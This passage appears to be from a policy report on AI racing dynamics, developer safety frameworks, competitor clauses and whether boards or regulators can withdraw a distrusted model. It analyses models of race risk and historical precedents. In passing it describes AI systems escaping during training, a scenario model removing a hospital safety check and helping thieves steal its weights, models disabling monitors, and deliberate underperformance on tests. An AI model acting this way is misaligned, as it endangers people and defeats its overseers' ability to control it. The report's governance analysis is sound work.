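These gaps come from published scores, but a company's best model may be unreleased. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, so a ranking of public models in those months would have made the company look weaker than it was.

Estimates of a lead are also based on past progress. A seven-month gap usually means that the rival now has what the leader had seven months ago. The strategic lead could be much shorter if progress is speeding up. A rival that moves twice as fast as the leader did over those seven months would reach the leader's current level in three and a half.

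Benchmarks leave out computing power too. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain wins its lead back largely because the President gives it other companies' chips. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI the way governments count planes or missiles, so two governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead, and each could believe it is falling behind.

Theft can end a lead quickly. A rival that steals a model's weights has the leader's capability as soon as it can run them, however large the measured lead was. Stolen methods help more slowly, because the thief still has to train a model. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

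If a leader's security is poor, a rival may steal any better model it builds, which weakens the case for continuing at full speed. Anthropic is using part of its delay to protect its model weights. Six weeks of security work could preserve more of a lead than six weeks of training would add, though nobody outside the company can check this.

### Rivals during OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 are the closest thing to a test of what a leading company loses by stopping. Its rivals kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, six days before OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the escape that led to the next pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training.

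Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, while Meta's was still arguing against one late that month.

The August pause did not visibly harm OpenAI. On 7 September Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a combined index, placed GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 joint first. By the end of the month Claude Opus 5.5 led. But Anthropic must have finished that model before OpenAI's September pause began, so the pause can't explain the model's success. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is a likelier cause of any loss, because OpenAI gave up a chance to respond.

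There is no clear evidence that either pause made OpenAI lose its position for long, and it has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. This doesn't show that pauses do little harm to a developer's position, because both were short and OpenAI's closest rival was also holding back some work in August. A training pause also affects models released months later, and because first place changes hands every few weeks, a two-week delay would be hard to see in the rankings.

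Anthropic's chief executive thinks the company gave up a large part of its lead by holding Mythos back. This is the best documented loss, and it is closer to what an overseer should expect from a real withdrawal.

### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model of how competition could lead careful people to take large risks. It works as follows:

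1. Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between zero and a maximum.
2. The team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster.

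Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When another team succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards its rivals. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the same quantity as *d* in the threshold formula.

Suppose all teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses *s*, the second team can undercut it and succeed with probability *s* − Δ, or accept defeat and get an average payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). The two options are worth the same when *s* = Δ/*e*. At any higher safety level, the second team does better by undercutting, so the leader goes no higher.

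A leader that is 0.2 ahead and considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster (enmity *e* = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 20% and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If *e* is only 0.2, the same lead allows complete safety. The leader wins in both cases, and all the danger comes from the precautions it drops to stop the second team from overtaking. An executive who considers losing to another American company as bad as a disaster would give up most of the safety that a lead could allow.

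The next table shows the chance of disaster when capability ranges from 0 to 2, so that skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
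| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity between them, and more information all make a disaster more likely. Armstrong and colleagues found the effect of information surprising. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut precautions than one that can only guess.

These results have exceptions. If capability ranges only from 0 to 1 and *e* is 0.5, two teams face a 42% chance of disaster when each knows both teams' capabilities and 56% when each knows only its own. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, adding teams can lower the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals.

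Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need to slow down together, so it would be rash to conclude that developers should hide their progress. The teams in the model also choose a safety level only once, so none of them can stop partway through in response to a warning sign.

### Models in which the leader holds back

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's success. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and find that a leader may be better off pausing even if its rival doesn't.

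The model has two competing states, and a catastrophe can be many times worse for them than losing. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no risk. Luck also affects who wins, so the stronger state can lose. A state that pauses slows down but can still come first, so "pausing" is closer to developing AI with full precautions than to stopping.

In one winner-takes-all race, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states raced. At the lower of the two levels of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues use, pausing alone cuts the leader's chance of winning to 62% and the chance of catastrophe from 15% to under 6%. Pausing is worthwhile if a catastrophe is at least 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. When the two states are level, it is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is almost nine times as bad. Near parity, both models can therefore produce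 a dangerous race unless people fear catastrophe much more than defeat.

The weaker state may not pause when the leader does. In the 88% case, it would race against a paused leader unless it thought a catastrophe was at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If that ratio is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses alone while the rival tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 3.6, both states pause. When the two states are level and the ratio is between about 1.6 and almost 9, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause.

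The model shows that self-interest doesn't always favour racing, but it can't show whether self-interest favours racing for the United States and China, because nobody has measured how bad their leaders think a catastrophe would be. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The 15% figure comes from surveys of experts.

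The result on information in *Racing to the Precipice* also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead let the size of a performance lead affect the chance of victory, and find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead decides them. In their model, news about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less. A developer might therefore want its rival to know about a nine-month lead but not a one-month lead.

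*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state that is behind will use a dangerous technology before learning how to make it safe. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the weaker state isn't very capable, the weaker state holds back unless it catches up. This suggests that a leader could give up part of its lead without provoking its rival into recklessness, provided it stopped before the lead ran out. The reserve in the case for restricted use would then protect against a reckless rival as well as against losing first place.

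*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more companies moves more of it to speed, consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding about the number of teams. Beyond a certain market size, companies race to AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, even though they expect to lose on average from reaching it. A board in that position might therefore not stop even if it accepted every argument about the danger. The paper's possible remedies include mergers, limits on resources, and ways for companies to commit themselves in advance.

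### An experiment on racing

All these models assume that people work out their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports what people did when they played such a race. The experiment recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 players, each running an imaginary company in a race against one other person.

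In every round both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They also earned points, which depended on both choices:

| Player's choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

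The prize is so much larger than the other payoffs that a single Unsafe move can be worth making. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player in the 90% group who plays Unsafe once wins outright but runs a 10% chance of a setback, and averages about 99 points. A player who always plays Safe ties and gets 59 points.

Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The 90% group was no more careful than the 60% group, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted it would be. The researchers also measured players' taste for risk with a separate gamble, but it didn't predict how they played.

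After these predictions failed, the researchers looked at how choices depended on the state of the race. The rival's last move had the clearest effect. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The type of analysis they had preregistered gave a smaller effect, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third, enough to raise a 58% chance to about 65%. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for each player's first move, and not significant (*p* = 0.113) when it didn't. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, with players further ahead more likely to play Unsafe again.

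Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that such patterns don't prove that one move caused the next. They also had no group that played without a rival, so the experiment can show how people behave while competing but not whether competition makes them take more risks.

We can learn even less from the game about boards and governments. The players were 28 years old on average and played for a few pounds. They decided alone, with two minutes for each move, and knew both the exact risk and how far ahead or behind they were. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas a misaligned system could kill people who had no say in the decision. The game also had no equivalent of a distrusted system and no option to stop and investigate.

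A board discusses its decisions, answers to other people and can ask for more evidence. This could make it more careful than a lone player, but each member could also leave it to someone else to object. If boards respond to rivals as the players did, seeing a competitor hold back might influence them more than another warning about the size of the risk.

### Rivals one month behind

In AI Futures Project's later scenario, OpenBrain is close to the parity that the formal models treat as most dangerous. Two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are one month behind. DeepCent is more than six months behind, until Chinese hackers steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 and DeepCent adapts it as its own model.

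The companies start taking risks long before anyone has to decide about Agent-4. NeuroMorph's model removes a safety check from hospital software to make it faster, and four patients die. NeuroMorph takes the model off the market and raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9%, compared with 3% at OpenBrain. It then retrains the model and uses the new version internally, although the misalignment may only have become harder to see. NeuroMorph feels it has no time to make sure, because OpenBrain's lead is growing.

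At first, Elaris keeps its model's reasoning in text that people can read, and it falls further behind despite having more computing power. It gives up readable reasoning once its researchers believe they can do so safely.

Yet the close race also makes it easier for the government to stop Agent-4. When the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down, Elaris has a model, Elara-3, that is almost as capable and turns out to be aligned. The President then has most of OpenBrain's computing power sold to Elaris. Withdrawing Agent-4 sets the government back about a month, but OpenBrain loses its lead. Because of that difference, a committee of executives and officials would disagree about whether to withdraw the system even if every member agreed about the evidence.

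The United States falls behind China for a few weeks, mainly because DeepCent's model has learned a great deal from the copy of Agent-4 that Chinese hackers stole with Agent-4's help. A longer American lead would not have prevented this, and neither would keeping Agent-4 in use.

The formal models mostly treat another developer as an added danger. In this scenario it is also a safeguard, because a second company can supply a replacement for a distrusted system and help to test it. But the scenario assumes slightly easier alignment and a more competent American government than *AI 2027* does. Models that different companies train in similar ways may well have similar faults. If Elara-3 had shared Agent-4's faults, the President would have given most of OpenBrain's computing power to another misaligned system.

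## Whether an oversight body can refuse

In AI Futures Project's later scenario, the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy of Agent-4. Most real oversight bodies couldn't give such an order. A board committee or regulator that wanted to stop a system would first have to find a rule that allowed it to, and then keep to its decision while staff, investors and customers objected.

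Many of the rules are in the developers' *safety frameworks*, published documents that specify which capabilities or risks require which safeguards, and who decides. Some frameworks contain a *competitor clause*, which makes the developer's duties depend on what rivals do or how close they are.

### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. For self-improvement, a model is Critical if it does research better than people or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024,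 and Agent-4 would meet both conditions.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for a year at a time. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, and can do so without waiting for the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and only the board can reverse it.

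The framework's thresholds are based on what a model can do, not on whether anyone trusts it. OpenAI lists the ability to undermine safeguards and deliberate underperformance in tests only as subjects for research. These behaviors affect what OpenAI must do about a model mainly once the model has reached High or Critical in one of the three tracked areas. If an overseer distrusted a less capable model, little in the framework would require anyone to stop it.

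The competitor clause applies when another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI publicly admits it is doing so, and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. When the clause was new, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

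OpenBrain could not have used OpenAI's clause to keep developing Agent-4, because the clause requires rigorous confirmation that the rival has already acted, and DeepCent was two months behind with no comparable system. OpenAI's rules would have required OpenBrain to halt development, but only until it had specified its own standard for Critical safeguards. The company would therefore have largely decided how long the halt lasted.

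OpenAI faced this rule for the first time with Astra. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra might have reached that level, and eleven days later Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. Some Astra training continued in the meantime, and OpenAI released the model in September. Late that month the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

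In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. The first review is an improvement for anyone worried about an Agent-4. The role of the oversight bodies is less clear, because OpenAI writes that its advisory group and board committee "may" review and oversee these decisions.

### Anthropic's policy

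Anthropic used to promise that it would reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, but it dropped this promise in February 2026 with version 3 of its policy. In the 8 July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's promises to delay depend on the competition. These promises cover "highly capable" models, those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost or that seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

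| Position of rivals | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can show that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their safety, and delay if it has to |
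| Strong evidence that one rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A rival is close and its safety is weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

The last row is the case the policy's own list leaves out, and it is the one OpenBrain was in. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in any situation and would "strongly consider" it, but an oversight body can't hold a company to that. The policy also doesn't define a "significant lead" in months.

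The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the decisions. Every three to six months they approve a Risk Report, which must explain why the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. For AI systems that a company relies on heavily, the policy recommends that every developer make a strong argument that the systems won't make a later global catastrophe much more likely through sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it.

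In a Risk Report, Anthropic may argue that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also have to approve the report. OpenAI's framework has no such rule.

The timetable is slow for a close race. If Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. OpenBrain made a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, which is more than four years' worth in 30 days.

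### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind also sets capability levels, and reviews a written safety case before releasing a model that has reached one. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could dangerously accelerate AI research. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, internal councils, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, make the decisions.

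In the same version, Google warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is looser than the other two clauses because it doesn't require Google to confirm what a rival has done, as OpenAI's does, or to get approval from anyone outside management, as Anthropic's does. Google has also set no explicit limit on misalignment risk, so a council that wanted to refuse a model would have no written standard to cite.

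### Competitor clauses

Anthropic defends its clause by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards and the others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a second reason. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, which gave the company a reason not to admit it. A company with a more flexible policy can more easily be honest about its models, and an oversight body needs that honesty.

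A conditional promise could also help companies slow down together. In Grace's game, each player does best by doing what the other does. If two developers each promise to match the other's safety, neither has to slow down first and risk the other not following. The second row of Anthropic's table works this way, provided the rivals can prove how safe they are.

The most serious objection is that these clauses release a company from its promise when keeping it would hurt the company most. Anthropic promises to stop when it has a long lead, which is when stopping would hurt it relatively little. First place in AI has recently changed hands about every seven weeks, so Anthropic might rarely have such a lead.

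Anthropic also judges for itself how close its rivals are, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell. Its promise to delay applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is near, so uncertainty favours continuing, and an executive who wants to continue can nearly always find a rival that might be close.

Small increases in risk also add up. Suppose four companies each use a system with an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each can point out that the other three already create a risk of about 9%, so its own system adds less than 3 percentage points. All four could make this argument, but their combined risk would be more than 11%.

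OpenAI's rule that it must stay safer than the rival helps a little, because two companies that both follow it can't keep lowering their safety standards in response to each other. But either could still lower its standards until it was only slightly safer than the least careful developer in the field.

Competitor clauses make more sense for misuse than for misalignment. If a rival's model will already help anyone build a weapon, criminals can use that one, and withholding a second model protects few people. But a rival's misaligned system doesn't reduce the danger from the developer's own. If both are in use, either could escape or sabotage its successor. An overseer should therefore be much less willing to accept "others are doing it" as a reason to use a distrusted system than as a reason to release a model that customers might abuse. Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's makes this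 distinction.

### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

In September 2024, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gained the power to delay a release until its concerns are addressed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. Its chair, Zico Kolter, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI restructured its for-profit business in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained terms that keep the committee under the non-profit foundation and able to halt releases. On safety questions, the directors of the for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

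This is a strong position for a company committee, but the power to halt releases would not have stopped Agent-4, which did its damage before any release. To stop internal use, the committee would have to rely on the board's general power to reverse the chief executive's decisions. OpenAI's public accounts of its 2026 pauses mostly describe decisions by staff and leaders, so they don't show whether the committee could impose a pause against their wishes.

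The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that they would eventually choose a majority of its directors. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to call for an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers.

The trust can't order anyone to switch off a model. It can withhold approval when Anthropic's case relies heavily on the danger from rivals, which is the argument that kept Agent-4 running. But management writes the report and could avoid the vote by arguing that the risk is low in itself. The trust would then have to call in outside reviewers, who are asked to comment within 30 days. The trust's greatest power is to replace directors, who can replace the chief executive, but that takes time too. Under the 2023 arrangement, a large enough majority of shareholders could also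 change the trust's powers without its consent.

### What outsiders can stop

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI earned every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The law gives officials no general power to switch off a dangerous model.

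New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on disclosure and fines. An earlier version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban.

The California law makes it harder for OpenAI to use its competitor clause. To comply with that law and with European rules, the company wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has no such clause. Under this framework, OpenAI must not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels without further safeguards, whatever rivals do. The framework also covers some internal use, where the danger is that a model will evade oversight. However, OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable and calls most of its tests for loss of control exploratory. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes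 and justifies material changes within 30 days.

The European Union has more power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the EU AI Act mainly regulates products on the European market. It exempts research and development before a model reaches that market, so it would largely not have applied to an unreleased American system like Agent-4. The law that Amodei proposed in November would close this gap by letting regulators block internal use.

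### Pressures on the people who decide

A body with the power to refuse may still find refusing too difficult, partly because the company depends on the system for its daily work. OpenAI wrote in August that it expected models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. A committee that withdrew such a model would also remove security protection the company relied on. The committee could prepare by having the company work with an older model for a week every few months and record what goes wrong. Otherwise it has to accept management's estimate of the damage a withdrawal would cause, and management may want to keep the system.

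The need for money adds to the pressure. OpenAI's directors may have to ignore shareholders on safety questions, but they still have to consider the company's need for cash. It had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in one quarter and depends on continued investment. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November, and they can sell as soon as they hear of a pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, told WBOI (*OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, 2026) that every leading company says it wants to develop AI the right way. She doubted whether the public could trust them to do so with "a competitor breathing down their neck".

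Overseers also depend on the people they oversee for information. In July OpenAI said it would take the Hugging Face incident to its committee and advisory group once it had finished its own review. That may be a sensible way to learn from an accident, but it involves the committee too late to stop one. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* noted that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, so staff could not have told the committee much at the time.

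OpenAI's monitoring has since improved. When a model reached the internet during training in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. These alerts go to OpenAI's own teams. A board committee could ask to receive the most serious alerts at the same time, instead of waiting for management to decide which to pass on.

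Anthropic's employees are a partial check on what its overseers hear, because they can object if a Risk Report is misleading. But in July the company stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see the full text, and required only that at least 200 employees see it. It said that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. The policy requires an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for outsiders to judge the risk.

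Insiders on the committee can make a refusal much less likely. Suppose a committee has ten members, four of them executives who always vote to continue, and needs six votes to stop. All six outsiders then have to vote to stop. If each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, the committee stops only 26% of the time. If the executives could speak but not vote, and four of the six outsiders were enough, it would stop 90% of the time. The executives know the most about the system, so it makes sense for them to attend, but they don't need a vote. Altman sat on OpenAI's first safety committee and left it in September 2024.

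### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Even a board with full legal authority can lose if the staff side with the person it has overruled. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board had six members, including Altman, and four made the decision. They said he had hindered their ability to do their job by not being "consistently candid" with them, but they did not say that OpenAI had built a dangerous model.

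The board gave few details, even to employees. Within three days, more than 700 of the roughly 770 staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because they would soon be able to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

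A law firm that later reviewed these events for OpenAI found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If she is right, the board had been poorly informed about safety, even though no particular model caused the crisis.

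The crisis is therefore weak evidence about how staff would react if a board withdrew an AI system. Employees were defending a chief executive many of them admired, and they had heard no convincing reason for his dismissal. A board that could show staff logs of a model disabling its monitors would be in a better position. Some staff would probably support it, since employees of every leading American laboratory have signed a letter asking for a way to slow the field down. But by one estimate only about 3% of OpenAI's employees had signed it, and withdrawing the best model could reduce the value of employees' shares.

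The directors had the votes to dismiss one man, but they couldn't run the company without its staff. Before stopping a system, a board should have its reasons ready to publish and know which senior people will carry out the order. A board that can't explain its decision to employees may have to reverse it within days, as these directors did.

### The Defense Department and Claude

In 2026 the US Defense Department tried to get rid of Claude, an AI system it already used. It had signed a contract with Anthropic in 2025 worth up to $200 million, and Claude was running on its classified networks. The Department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

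Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, which would stop defence contractors from using Claude in their work for his department. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude on his terms. Anthropic pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because Hegseth was treating Claude as both dangerous and essential.

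On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but allowed the Defense Department and some others six months to phase them out. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces used Claude in strikes on Iran within hours of his order. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. Months later, according to a Business Today headline that still used the phrase "Pentagon blacklist", Anthropic had expanded its business with the government through another agency.

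The Department distrusted the supplier, and nobody claimed that Claude was working against its users. It was therefore fairly safe to keep using Claude during the six-month phase-out, but it would not have been safe to keep using an Agent-4. The length of the phase-out was also a political choice, so it doesn't show how quickly the Department could have removed Claude in an emergency.

Still, this customer had a presidential order behind it and other suppliers willing to replace Claude, and the time it was allowed for the switch was three times as long as OpenBrain's entire lead. A developer could probably switch faster, because its older models run on the same machines, though it may also have far more work that depends on the new one. OpenAI can halt a research job in 35 seconds, but its board can't infer from that how long the company could manage without the model. An oversight body should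 find this out before it has reason to distrust the system, because if the company could manage for only a few days, the body can't credibly threaten a longer withdrawal.

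## Four historical decisions under pressure from a rival

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department distrusted the supplier, not Claude itself. Other governments and companies have doubted a technology they were using or building when giving it up might have helped a rival. Four such decisions concerned a bomb, a cipher, a missile and an airliner. For each, the records show who decided, why they had doubts, what they feared from the rival and what they learned afterwards.

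### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test. Most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years, but by 1949 nearly everyone in Washington had forgotten this or never heard it, and the news came as a shock. Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which they expected to be about a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. The physicist Edward Teller had argued for one for years, but nobody yet knew how to make it work.

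The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October 1949. Eight of its nine members attended, and none would endorse the project. They gave it a better than even chance of success within five years, but their main objection was that the bomb would have no upper limit to its power, so using it would mean killing civilians on an enormous scale (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

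Six of the eight advisers wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the hydrogen bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the promise to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge, and thought the United States could very probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge. The 1958 test moratorium also relied on the ability to detect tests.

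The advisers also wrote that an American hydrogen bomb programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a hydrogen bomb. They wanted the country to produce more atomic bombs and improve them, partly by "boosting", which uses a small amount of nuclear fusion to make an atomic bomb more efficient. They were therefore proposing that the country give up one weapon and rely on others it already understood.

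The Commission split. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, and two other commissioners opposed the crash programme, while Lewis Strauss and Gordon Dean supported it. President Truman then asked Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence to advise him. They recommended going ahead, though Lilienthal had serious misgivings, and met Truman for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. When they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice, and he announced the decision the same day.

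Truman's question was reasonable, but the scientists had already accepted that the Russians might succeed. They disagreed with him about how much a Russian success would matter, and seven minutes left little time to discuss that.

During 1950 physicists calculated that Teller's original design would not work. He and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one early the next year, and on 1 November 1952 the United States set off a hydrogen explosion of ten megatons. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that was partly hydrogen-fuelled. Its yield was a few hundred kilotons, probably less than that of an all-fission bomb the Americans had tested nine months earlier. The Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

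Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, an article of 1975, argued that the United States could have waited safely. York was no outsider to the programme. He had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government set up in 1952 largely to speed up work on hydrogen bombs. He imagined two alternative histories in which the United States takes its advisers' advice and the Soviet Union ignores this restraint:

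| | First large American hydrogen bomb test | First Soviet one |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In both alternatives, the Soviet test of August 1953 alarms the United States into a crash programme. York thought this programme would have taken no longer than the real one, and perhaps less time, because American computers had improved much since 1950. In his worst case, the two countries test at about the same time. He thought a few months either way would not have mattered, since building a useful number of weapons takes years after a successful test, and the United States could produce them faster. In 1955 it had more than ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union.

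York's most probable alternative is open to doubt because it assumes that the American test of 1952 helped Soviet scientists, by showing them that a much better design existed and perhaps by giving them fallout to analyse. Soviet scientists later said they had bungled the fallout analysis, and historians still dispute how they arrived at their design. York's worst case doesn't depend on that assumption. It also doesn't depend on Soviet goodwill, which matters because Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have gone ahead whatever the Americans did.

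York also had the advantage of knowing how long the Soviet Union took to build a hydrogen bomb. The advisers had thought it far from certain that the Soviets would have one within ten years, but they had one within six years. The advice would still have been fairly safe, because it relied on the existing American arsenal rather than the forecast. York believed this mistake was part of a pattern. Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011) quotes his complaint that American policies had made the arms race go faster than the country's security required.

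In the case York describes, the older weapons were good enough and the rival's progress was visible from abroad. A developer deciding whether to withdraw its best AI model may have the first advantage for a few months, if its previous model can still do most of the work. It is less likely to have the second, because a rival can use a new model internally for months without anyone outside noticing, whereas a hydrogen bomb test spreads radioactive material that other countries can collect.

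### The Enigma cipher, 1941–43

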